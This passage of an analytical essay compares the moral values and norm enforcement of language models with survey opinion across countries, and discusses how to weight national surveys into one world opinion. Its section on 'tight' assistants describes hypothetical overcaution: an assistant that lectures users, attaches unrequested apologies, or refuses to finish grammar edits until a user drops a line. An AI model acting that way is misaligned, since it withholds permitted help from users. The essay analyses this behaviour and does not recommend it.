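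Of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors, four were too strict and six too lenient, so they are not evidence that the model overestimates how strict Americans are. It rated reading in church 2.73, while Americans rated it 6.43, perhaps because they pictured someone with a Bible. It rated kissing at the movies 7.41, while Americans rated it 4.57.

A newer test, *NormGym* (2026), measures whether models can learn norms that they could not simply recall. Seven language model agents try to work out 50 norms by interacting with others. After each of 200 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores from 1 to 7 how accurately the agent has described the norm. Thirty people checked samples of these scores and generally agreed with them, but they saw the score and the reasons for it first, which makes agreement more likely.

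Both tests measure knowledge of norms, but a model that knows norms well could enforce them strictly or loosely. To score a model's tightness, researchers could ask for its own ratings of Gelfand's 180 combinations of behavior and situation, and compare the average with those of the 33 nations. They would also have to measure how the model acts, which they could do by writing messages in which a user mentions breaking a norm in passing and counting how often the model comments, warns or refuses. Adding an excuse to each message would show how much excuses matter. If the model criticized the user in 40 of 100 conversations without an excuse and in 10 of 100 with one, the excuse would have prevented three quarters of the criticism.

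### The same breach with a tight and a loose assistant

A man asks an assistant to help him write a condolence letter to a colleague. He mentions that he listened to a football match on headphones at the back of the church during her father's funeral.

Before writing anything, a tight assistant would tell him that this was disrespectful and that other mourners may have noticed. It would put an apology in the letter. If he explained that he was nervous about a bet, it would say that was no excuse. If he had been waiting for news of his daughter's operation, it might accept the reason but tell him he should have waited outside.

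A loose assistant would write the letter without mentioning the headphones. If he asked whether he had done something wrong, it would answer that most people consider headphones inappropriate at a funeral. Both assistants have the same norm, and neither would lie to him about it.

The tight assistant helps him if his grieving colleague saw the headphones and is hurt. If she didn't see them, she will learn from the apology something she would have been happier not knowing. The loose assistant takes him at his word that he wants a letter and not a judgment, but he may never learn why she has stopped talking to him.

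The 57-country data do not show which of the two most people would prefer. An assistant can't hit people or gossip about them, so words are its main sanction, and people in tight countries are no more approving of an angry remark than people in loose ones. But the participants were judging angry remarks between people, and many who would resent one from a stranger might welcome a gentle, private comment from an assistant. The data also don't cover excuses, which the experiments on intent in ten societies found carry more weight in some societies than in others.

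### Liberal norms, strictly enforced

An assistant can hold liberal moral opinions and still enforce them tightly. For example, it might see nothing wrong with divorce or homosexuality and believe that husbands and wives are equals. If a man asks it to correct the grammar in a wedding speech that says a wife should obey her husband, a loose assistant corrects the grammar. A tight one tells him the line is sexist and suggests a replacement, and in the extreme case refuses to continue until he removes it.

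Societies and AI systems can also enforce traditional norms loosely. An assistant might think the woman in the unhappy marriage should stay, and say so if she asks for its view. But if she asks only how to find an apartment, it would help her find one.

Users who complain that an assistant preaches at them may therefore be objecting to how strictly it enforces norms as much as to its values. If a developer replaced the liberal norms with those of most Nigerians or Indians but kept the enforcement equally strict, the assistant would return the man's speech without a lecture but would lecture the woman looking for an apartment.

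## Where the values of current models lie

An assistant that objects to the word "obey" in a wedding speech reflects liberal views of marriage and habitually enforces them. To find out whose moral views models resemble, most researchers give models and people the same questionnaires and compare the answers. A few ask the models for advice instead.

### The first comparisons

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) asked OpenAI's GPT each World Values Survey question 1,000 times, to roughly match the size of a national sample, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from the answers in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

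The researchers also calculated how strongly GPT's average answers correlated with those of each country's population. This similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States rose. The correlation across 49 nations was −0.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. Similarity rose with national income and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which were even better predictors, with correlations of 0.85 each. On some dimensions of the data, GPT was an outlier that resembled no nation.

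The resemblance went beyond opinions. In one test, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that go together. Westerners tend to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

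A year later, Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map. All five were near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, although naming another country in the prompt could shift their answers. The study did not test other companies' models.

### Newer models and more countries

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared eight models with public opinion in 66 countries and territories on 144 World Values Survey questions. The models included GPT-5, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model was asked to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". The study therefore measured whose views the models treat as typical of humans, which may differ from the views they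 would give as their own.

The score for a question runs from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn the model's estimate into the real result. Suppose a question has four answers. A model estimates that 40 percent of people choose the first and 60 percent the second, but the real figures are 20 and 80. If 20 percent of people moved one step, the estimate would match the result, so the distance is 0.2. The score is then 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93.

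GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.89 for Chile, 0.82 for China and 0.79 for Egypt. Its error (1 minus the score) was about twice as large for Egypt as for the United States.

The countries the models matched best included non-Western ones, such as Thailand and Mongolia. This is partly because any guess near the international average will do well for a country with typical opinions. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by comparing DeepSeek-R1's estimates with the average of all the human answers. The average matched opinion in Chile and Mongolia better than the model did. The model matched opinion in the United States about as well as the average did, and opinion in several developed countries better. So the model still leaned toward rich countries after this adjustment.

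Models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results in their training text, which weakens all of these studies. Wightman, Bied and De Bie's *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore used the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, for their own answers, and measured how closely each model's answers matched each respondent's.

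On average, the models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians. The gap in agreement was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under half a step on a question with five answers. Bulgaria and Sweden both belong to the European Union, so "Western" is too broad a description of the models' values.

The models also agreed more with people who had more education and money, and less with religious people. Among religious groups, agreement was lowest with Muslims. But these differences did not explain the gaps between countries, which hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of education, income, religion and other traits.

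The scores are less useful for ranking the models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall agreement, but both tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

### One model in many languages

Prompting a model in a country's language may not bring its answers close to public opinion there. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 13 survey questions about whether various acts are justifiable. They asked the questions in the languages of each country's survey, ten times per language. The answers varied between languages, but they were still closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) likewise argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model can be fluent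 in a language without representing its speakers' culture.

Vicario and colleagues also measured how far apart countries are morally. For each pair of countries, they squared the difference between the average answers to each item, averaged the squares and took the square root. If there were only two items, and the averages differed by 1 point on one and by 3 on the other, the distance would be √((1 + 9)/2), or 2.24. They calculated the distances once from the surveys and once from the model's answers in each country's languages.

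The model placed Western countries closer to much of the rest of the world than they are in the surveys. Distances among Western countries, and among non-Western ones, stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model thus reduced the differences that a user in Cairo or Lagos would be most likely to notice.

Most of this reduction came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. In all languages, the model's answers on these subjects clustered in the range typical of Western publics. The paper's results section calls the model more restrictive than non-Western publics, but this conflicts with its discussion section, which says Western publics accept these acts more and so implies that the model was more permissive.

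The pattern was different for other subjects. The model was stricter than people about bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, which it condemned almost without exception. It was more tolerant of political violence than the public in most countries, and its answers on that subject varied more than public opinion does. Making the model stricter about everything would therefore not make it match world opinion.

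### Advice on ten dilemmas

People ask an assistant for advice more often than they ask it to rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a couple with young children have been unhappy for years, and both families believe divorce is wrong. Others involve an arranged match, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and a manager who has made a bad decision.

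The imagined users came from ten countries. The American version was in English and did not name the country. Each of the other nine countries had three versions: one in a local language (English for Nigeria), one in that language with a sentence naming the country, and one in English with that sentence. This makes 28 versions of each dilemma and, with three models, 840 responses in total.

Two other language models rated each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an anchor, a number on the same scale that represents opinion in the user's country, taken from a World Values Survey question.

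On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85) and above average for India (0.82). Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the anchors (−0.43). By topic, the gaps were largest for the wife's career (1.85), the arranged match (1.78) and the unhappy marriage (1.44). On work, the advice was more deferential than the anchors (−0.26), and the models tended to advise caution even when users said they had a better plan than their manager's.

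The anchors are too rough to support the comparison between Nigeria and Japan. For four of the ten dilemmas, the anchor is between 1.00 and 1.09 for Nigeria and exactly 5.00 for Japan. These are practically the ends of the scale, so the models' advice could hardly be more collectivist than the Nigerian anchor or more individualist than the Japanese one.

The anchor for the two marriage dilemmas may not measure views on divorce. It puts Americans (2.10) closer to the collectivist end than Indians (2.39), although Indians are nearly three times as likely as Americans to tell Pew that divorce is unacceptable. In the audit, the divorce question is Q45, but Vicario and colleagues list it as Q185.

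The ratings themselves, before the subtraction, are more informative. The table shows averages over the three models and ten dilemmas.

| User's country | Local language, country not named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.23 | – |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 |
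| China | 3.95 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 |
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 |

The models appear to have given Nigerians and the Japanese about equally individualist advice, with average ratings of 3.9 for Nigerians and 3.7 for the Japanese over all three versions. The two countries' gaps differ by 2.28 points, but about nine tenths of that difference comes from the anchors. This reading is simpler than Jeripity Venkata's, which attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text.

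The ratings have their own problems. The study had a single author and no human raters. The two AI judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58) and may share the bias they were used to detect. Both could also see each user's country, so the low figures for India may partly reflect the judges' assumptions about Indians.

Some of the dilemmas also encourage individualist advice. In one, a doctor has recommended therapy for a person with severe anxiety, but the family objects. Advising the person to see a therapist would probably count as individualist, though many Nigerian doctors would give the same advice.

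The finding about deference at work is more secure. The dilemmas about a manager, a doctor and disappointed parents all use the same anchor, but the models leaned toward individualism on the doctor and the parents, so the anchor can't explain the difference. Their caution about the manager may reflect the risk of losing a job more than respect for rank.

### How much of the measurement is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad question whether anyone can yet say where a particular model lies on the cultural map. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models in English, first ten times with an identical prompt and then with 30 prompts that differed in wording and in tone, which was neutral, friendly or combative. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

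ratio = (*σ*<sub>seed</sub> + *σ*<sub>prompt</sub>) / *σ*<sub>culture</sub>

Each *σ* is a standard deviation. The first measures how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, the second how much they vary across the 30 prompts, and the third how much the models' average answers differ from one another. Suppose a model's answers on abortion have a standard deviation of 0.4 with one prompt and 1.1 across prompts, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ratio is (0.4 + 1.1)/1.2, or 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

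The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42 percent) of the 117 pairs of model and question that had one. Abortion was the least reliable question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

The table shows the positions of seven models with the neutral tone. Higher numbers in the third column mean more self-expression values, and higher numbers in the fourth mean more secular-rational values.

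| Model | Origin | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Questions with ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
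| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

All ten models that answered enough questions to have a position were in the self-expression half of the map, and their average was close to the position Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models. The models agreed less on the vertical axis, where four of the ten were in the traditional half and two Qwen models of different sizes were more than four units apart. These data support the claim that models lean toward self-expression, but not that they are uniformly secular.

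A high ratio also casts less doubt on the finding that models lean Western than on rankings of models, because it compares models with one another and not with people. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two other models rated homosexuality 10, "always justifiable", every time. If all 12 models had answered between 8 and 10, small changes in wording could have hidden the differences between them, but all would still have been far from Nigerian opinion.

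Nine of the 12 models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the large assistants that most people use may be either more stable or less stable than these. The prompts also told each model that it was a human being, often an average one, so the answers may be predictions of what people would say, as in the study by Liu and colleagues.

Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers adapted for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride, so neither model has a position. Wightman and colleagues also left out eight questions that at least one model always refused, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. Refusals therefore remove some of the questions on which countries differ most.

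### Why models lean toward the West

Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training text, because much of it comes from the internet, where English and people in rich countries are overrepresented. Consistent with this, GPT is more similar to populations in which a larger share of people use the internet (a correlation of 0.69).

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matches similar countries to GPT-4 and is closer to the United States than to China. Nguyen and Ahmad tested three Qwen models, which are also Chinese, and all three were in the self-expression half of the map. If training text alone explained models' values, we would expect Chinese models to be closer to Chinese opinion, so these results weaken that explanation. They don't refute it, because Chinese developers probably also use a great deal of English text, and perhaps text written by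 American models.

However, *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found distinct cultural perspectives in the American model ChatGPT and the Chinese model ErnieBot. Two models can differ in this way and still both be closer to Western opinion than most of the world's people are.

The people who rate models' answers during training may add to the lean. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study that found models trained on these ratings lean toward the opinions of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans. Liu and colleagues also found that models match the newest wave of the World Values Survey better than older ones, and suggest this is because the raters are people living today. The large amount of recent text on the internet could have the same effect.

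Developers also write rules for their models. Jeripity Venkata links Claude's individualist advice to the written principles Anthropic uses in training, which he says encode personal autonomy. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same average gap (0.92) as Claude (0.89), so Anthropic's principles can't be the only cause. *Faithful or evasive?* cites research in which Chinese and American models cluster more by their developers' alignment strategy than by nationality.

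Wightman and colleagues report that in Europe, most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights when questions concern gay people or equality between women and men. Rules or raters are also a likely reason for this result. The internet contains much hostility toward gay people and toward equality between the sexes, so a model that only imitated its training text would probably be less consistent.

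The way the lean is measured can change how large it looks and where a single model lands, but it probably doesn't create the lean. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the lean comes less from training text than from asking models ten questions in English. But a similar lean appears with a different survey, with questions in local languages and, less reliably, in the advice models give.

Nearly all of these studies tested finished models, which makes it hard to separate the effects of training text, raters and rules. Researchers could separate them by asking one model the same questions after each stage of its training. If the model already leans the same way before raters have judged any answers, the text alone is enough to cause the lean. If the lean appears only afterward, it was caused by something the developer added.

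## Combining national surveys into one world opinion

Researchers have mostly compared language models with one country's public at a time. A developer who wanted a model to follow world opinion would need a single worldwide result for each moral question. Pew reports medians for its 25-country survey but doesn't weight them by population, so Sweden's 8.5 million adults count for as much as India's billion.

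### The weighted share

Population weighting multiplies each country's share by its number of adults, adds up the products and divides by the total number of adults:

world share = (*N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + … + *N*ₖ*p*ₖ) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₖ)

*N* is a country's adult population, *p* is the share of its adults who give a certain answer, and *k* is the number of countries. Each country's adult population is its total population minus its number of children, both of which UNICEF lists. The table applies the formula to disapproval of homosexuality, using the national percentages from Evans and colleagues.

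| Country | Adults (millions) | Unacceptable (percent) | Adults who disapprove (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,034 | 59 | 610 |
| United States | 274 | 39 | 107 |
| Indonesia | 202 | 93 | 188 |
| Brazil | 163 | 28 | 46 |
| Nigeria | 125 | 96 | 120 |
| Turkey | 65 | 80 | 52 |
| The other 19 | 757 | 24 | 179 |
| All 25 | 2,620 | 49.7 | 1,301 |

By this estimate, almost exactly half of adults in these 25 countries disapprove of homosexuality. If 60 percent of Indians had disapproved instead of 59, the share would have been just over half. Sampling error alone can change the Indian figure by more than a point, so we can't tell from the survey whether most adults in these countries disapprove.

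The next table gives the weighted results for nine questions, in percent. The last column adds 18 countries that Pew surveyed in 2013 but not in 2025, including China, Pakistan, Russia, the Philippines and Egypt. It combines their 2013 answers with today's populations.

| Question | Median of 25 countries | 25 countries, weighted | Weighted without India | 43 countries, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
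| Affairs unacceptable | 77 | 78 | 79 | 78 |
| Marijuana unacceptable | 52 | 66 | 56 | – |
| Gambling unacceptable | 49 | 65 | 53 | 64 |
| Belief in God necessary for morality | 31 | 65 | 52 | – |
| Abortion unacceptable | 32 | 58 | 52 | 54 |
| Alcohol unacceptable | 24 | 51 | 34 | 50 |
| Homosexuality unacceptable | 28 | 50 | 44 | 56 |
| Divorce unacceptable | 12 | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| Contraceptives unacceptable | 8 | 28 | 15 | 24 |

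Weighting makes the results stricter mainly because 13 of the 25 countries are Western, but they have only a quarter of the adults. On abortion and on whether morality requires God, weighting turns the stricter view from a minority into a clear majority. On affairs it changes almost nothing, because people condemn them nearly everywhere. Divorce and contraception remain acceptable to most people, or at least not unacceptable, under every method in the table.

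### How much depends on India and China

India has 39 percent of the adults in the 25 countries but about 18 percent of the world's adults. A change of 10 points in Indian opinion therefore moves the weighted result by about 4 points. Without India, disapproval of alcohol drops from 51 to 34 percent, and only a slim majority still says that morality requires God.

China, which has more adults than India (about 1.15 billion), is not among the 25 countries, and Pew Research Center has no valid Chinese figure on God and morality. With China included, the share answering "necessary" would remain a majority only if at least 17 percent of Chinese adults gave that answer. The share would be 49 percent using the 14 percent figure for China that Pew withdrew, and 55 percent if Chinese adults answered like Japanese adults. So it is unknown whether most of the world's adults think that morality requires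 God, even though nearly two thirds do in the countries Pew surveyed.

For homosexuality, adding the older surveys makes a disapproving majority more likely. Pew Research Center found in 2013 that 61 percent of Chinese disapproved, as did 72 percent of Russians and 85 percent of Pakistanis. Across the 43 countries, the weighted share who disapprove is 56 percent, and leaving India out lowers it by less than a point. The added figures are old, which weakens this estimate. The majority would disappear if disapproval in the 18 countries had fallen by an average of 16 points since 2013, weighted by population. Disapproval fell by that much in Mexico over the same period, but it rose in Nigeria and didn't change in Indonesia.

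The size of the majority that considers abortion unacceptable depends partly on how researchers ask people in China. In 2013, 37 percent of Chinese respondents told Pew that abortion is unacceptable, about half the share in Brazil. But King's College London reports that only 5 percent of Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey in 2018 found abortion justifiable, slightly fewer than in Brazil. If Chinese disapproval on Pew's question were now as high as Brazil's, the weighted share who consider abortion unacceptable across the 43 countries would be 64 percent instead of 54.

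### Other ways to count

Giving each country one vote is the most obvious alternative, and researchers can do it by accident. According to Liu and colleagues, the World Values Survey has more than 1,000 respondents in each country, large or small. Pooling the raw answers therefore gives countries roughly equal weight. In Pew's data, the unweighted average disapproval of homosexuality across the 25 countries is 35 percent, and a majority disapproves in only six of them.

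A defender of this rule could say that each country has its own moral tradition, and that a small tradition deserves as much weight as a large one. The United Nations General Assembly also gives each state one vote. But under this rule, one Swede counts for as much as 122 Indians. In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise for votes in international bodies, weighting countries by the square root of their population. This reduces India's share of the total from 39 percent under weighting by population to 16 percent, and gives a disapproval rate of 42 percent.

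A company might prefer to weight countries by their number of AI users, since those are the people who receive its model's answers. Suppose that half of American adults and a fifth of Indian adults used an assistant. Of all adults in the two countries, 56 percent call divorce unacceptable. If users in each country had the same opinions as other adults there, the share among users would be 48 percent, turning a majority into a minority. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because early users tend to be young and educated, and young and educated people object less to most of the behaviors Pew asked about. Weighting by users can also reinforce itself, because people who find a model's moral views offensive may stop using it, and their opinions then count for less in the next version.

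Once developers have weighted the answers, they also have to choose how to combine them. With a ten-point scale, they could take the average or the median. If five people rate an act 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10, the average is 4.6 and the median is 3. The person who answered 7 could raise the average to 5.2 by exaggerating to 10, but the median would stay at 3. The median is therefore harder to manipulate, but it ignores how far the other answers are from it.

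A model that follows the majority can overrule the same minority on question after question. If the same 60 percent of people agree with one another on 100 questions, the model sides with them 100 times, and the other 40 percent never get their way. Averaging doesn't necessarily help. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), which studies rules that a system applies repeatedly, cites earlier work that averaged two groups' rules for ranking options. In some cases, the resulting rankings almost never agreed with the minority's.

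One way to protect minorities is to require support from every group. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes training a language model on principles chosen with public input. The researchers scored each proposed principle by multiplying the estimated shares of each opinion group that agreed with it. If Swedes and Nigerians were the two groups, "affairs are unacceptable" would score 0.77 × 0.83, or 0.64. "Homosexuality is unacceptable" would score 0.05, and the opposite statement would score at most 0.04. A model built this way would probably have no principle about homosexuality. The result depends heavily on the cut-off score, which the researchers set so that their public list had as many distinct ideas as the standard list they compared it with.

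A model that reproduced the whole distribution could report that about four in ten adults in the surveyed countries object to divorce. It could also pick an answer at random in those proportions, but then two women with the same problem might get opposite moral verdicts. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can match a combined distribution perfectly and be wrong about every group in it. In their example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the right total of 50 percent. A developer would therefore have to check the model's estimates for each country separately.

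### Majorities that contradict each other

Moral opinions are often linked, and majorities on linked questions can be inconsistent even if no individual is. Suppose Amina, Bruno and Chen all agree that divorce is always wrong if and only if two statements are true: breaking a solemn promise is always wrong, and divorce breaks a solemn promise.

| | Breaking a solemn promise is always wrong | Divorce breaks a solemn promise | Divorce is always wrong |
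|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Bruno thinks that spouses who agree to part release each other from the promise, and Chen thinks that people may break some promises. Each of the three is consistent, but a model that adopted the majority answer in every column would not be, because its answers would include both reasons for condemning divorce and the view that divorce isn't always wrong.

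Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. According to *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986. It can occur on any court where several judges vote. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) traces the debate to the United States Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*.

A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the reasons and deducing the conclusion from them, which would condemn divorce here. It can also vote only on the conclusion, which would not condemn it. Neither method is obviously better. The first makes the model's answers coherent, but two of the three people reject the resulting verdict. The second matches the majority's verdict but leaves the model without a justification that most of the three share.

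Cleverer voting rules don't entirely remove the problem. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) cites a 2002 proof by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit that no procedure can accept every consistent combination of personal opinions, treat all people and all questions alike, decide each question only by people's answers to it, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments. For instance, using people's votes on the reasons to determine the conclusion means treating some questions differently from others.

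Pew mainly asked people for their conclusions, so its survey doesn't show how often the dilemma occurs in world opinion. The problem would arise if a developer turned the world's majority views into a list of general principles for a model to apply. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) examines ways to get a decision from such a list, including taking a majority vote among the principles and giving one principle priority. When these methods lead to different decisions, the list doesn't settle which one is right, and whoever applies it has to choose the method.

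Even when majority opinions are consistent with each other, few people may hold all of them. In the 25 countries, 65 percent say that morality requires God and 58 percent condemn abortion, but as few as 23 percent could hold both views. The actual share is probably much larger, because religious people are more likely to hold each view.

### One answer for Sweden and Nigeria

Suppose a model gave every user the majority answer of the 25 countries. The table shows the percentage of adults in four countries who did not give that answer. It leaves out homosexuality and alcohol, on which the 25 countries are split almost evenly.

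| World majority answer | Sweden | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affairs are unacceptable | 23 | 10 | 23 | 17 |
| Marijuana is unacceptable | 41 | 77 | 19 | 17 |
| Gambling is unacceptable | 68 | 71 | 17 | 28 |
| Morality requires belief in God | 90 | 69 | 15 | 23 |
| Abortion is unacceptable | 95 | 53 | 33 | 14 |
| Divorce is not unacceptable | 4 | 23 | 65 | 55 |
| Contraceptives are not unacceptable | 1 | 8 | 48 | 47 |
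| Average | 46 | 44 | 31 | 29 |
| Average if the model followed the country's own majority | 17 | 24 | 27 | 27 |

If a model followed the world majority instead of the Swedish majority, the share of Swedes who disagree with its answers would rise from 17 to 46 percent. For Nigerians, the share would rise by only 2 percentage points, because the world majority's answers are close to their own except on divorce, where the world majority is more permissive. The answers are close partly because India has so much weight in the sample and agrees with Nigeria on all seven questions.

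No single answer on homosexuality could suit both Sweden and Nigeria. If the model condemned it, 95 percent of Swedes would disagree, and if it did not, 96 percent of Nigerians would. Reporting that opinion is evenly divided would be accurate for the 25 countries together but about 45 points off in each of these two.

### Strength of feeling and frankness

A weighted share counts a mild objection as much as a deep conviction. Suppose six of ten people rate an act 4 on the ten-point justifiability scale and the other four rate it 10. If a developer splits the scale in half, 60 percent reject the act. But the average rating is 6.4, which is on the permissive side, because the minority feels much more strongly. Averaging accounts for strength of feeling, though it assumes that people in Seoul and Lagos mean the same thing by a 10, and the evidence on measurement invariance gives reasons to doubt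 this.

How strongly people feel about an issue also differs from how much they have at stake in it. A gay man in Lagos has far more to lose from his neighbors' disapproval than they have from his relationship, but his vote counts the same as each of theirs. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities. The paper treats people's preferences as evidence about what is right, not as the final standard.

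The share of people who hold an opinion also doesn't show why they hold it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, oppose any use of combined human preferences as the target for AI, partly because people hold systematic misconceptions about facts. They would require factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law whatever people prefer, and let models adapt to local values on the many other questions. On this view, a developer should discount a parent's approval of beating children if it rests on a false belief about how children turn out without it. But developers can't identify such parents from a survey that records only whether people approve.

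Some people also hide their views from interviewers. Nigerian law punishes gay relationships with prison, and few people there would tell an interviewer that they see nothing wrong with them. In liberal countries, some people who disapprove may keep quiet for fear of seeming bigoted. If one in ten of the Indians who told Pew they disapprove did not actually disapprove, the weighted share who disapprove across the 25 countries would fall from 49.7 to 47.3 percent. If disapproval in the 13 Western countries were 5 points higher than reported, the share would rise to 51 percent.

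Researchers can estimate opinions that people hide with a list experiment. They show half of the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "homosexuality is acceptable". Each person says only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own view of it. The method needs large samples, and Pew didn't use it for these questions.

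### People the surveys leave out

The world has about 5.8 billion adults, and 45 percent of them live in the 25 countries. Adding the 18 countries from 2013 raises the proportion to 75 percent. Countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Vietnam and Iran are still missing, as are most places at war. Pew's American sample also excludes people in institutions, such as prisons.

The missing quarter of the world's adults could change which view is the majority on some questions but not others. If the 2013 answers still hold, at least 58 percent of the world's adults condemn affairs and at most 44 percent object to contraceptives, whatever people in the missing countries think. But disapproval of homosexuality could be anywhere from 42 to 67 percent, and disapproval of abortion from 41 to 66 percent. The true figures are very unlikely to be near the ends of these ranges, since that would require near-unanimity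 among people as different as Vietnamese and Ethiopians.

Surveys of adults also leave out children. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* puts the number of people under 18 at about 2.4 billion in 2025 and projects 2.0 billion in 2100. Nearly half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with about a fifth of Americans and Swedes. If children in the 25 countries grew up to hold the current views of adults in their country, 57 percent would disapprove of homosexuality, compared with 49.7 percent of today's adults.

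Weighting countries by total population, a common shortcut, in effect gives each child the opinion of the adults around them. For the 25 countries, this raises disapproval of homosexuality from 49.7 to 52 percent, creating a majority by counting children who weren't surveyed. However, children often grow up to disagree with their parents. A developer who cared about future generations could extend recent trends instead, but these point in different directions, as they do on divorce in Kenya and India.

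## What a model that followed world opinion would do differently

A developer who has decided how to weight countries still needs a rule that connects opinion to the model's behavior. Suppose the weighted result is that 65 percent of adults in Pew's 25 countries consider gambling morally unacceptable, and a user asks the model to plan an evening at a casino. The model could refuse, add a warning, suggest another activity or simply look up the opening hours, and the percentage alone doesn't determine which it should do.

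### Three rules

Under a verdict rule, the model gives the majority's answer as its own, so it would tell the user that gambling is wrong. It might still plan the evening, depending on a separate choice about how strictly it enforces norms.

Under a premise rule, the model gives advice that assumes the majority's view. It might suggest a concert instead of a casino, or plan a single hour at the casino with a small stake, without ever calling gambling wrong.

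Under a dispute rule, the model uses survey figures only to determine whether a moral question is disputed, not which side is right. If the question is disputed, the model describes the main positions without taking a side; otherwise, it states the shared view. Someone who asks for help with a casino trip hasn't raised a moral question, so the model plans the trip.

The dispute rule needs a cut-off. If a question is disputed when at least a third of adults are on the smaller side, then in the 25 countries the wrongness of affairs and the acceptability of contraception are settled, while marijuana, gambling, God and morality, abortion, alcohol, homosexuality and divorce are disputed. With a cut-off of a quarter, contraception would be disputed too, because 28 percent object to it. But adding Pew's older surveys brings the total to 43 countries, where only 24 percent object, so contraception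 would be settled even with the lower cut-off.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes closest to the dispute rule. Under the spec, a model should generally respond to moral questions by presenting laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should clearly say that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, are wrong. It should also give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If "acceptance" meant world opinion and the evidence favored neither side, a 200-word answer about gambling would give 130 words to the case against it.

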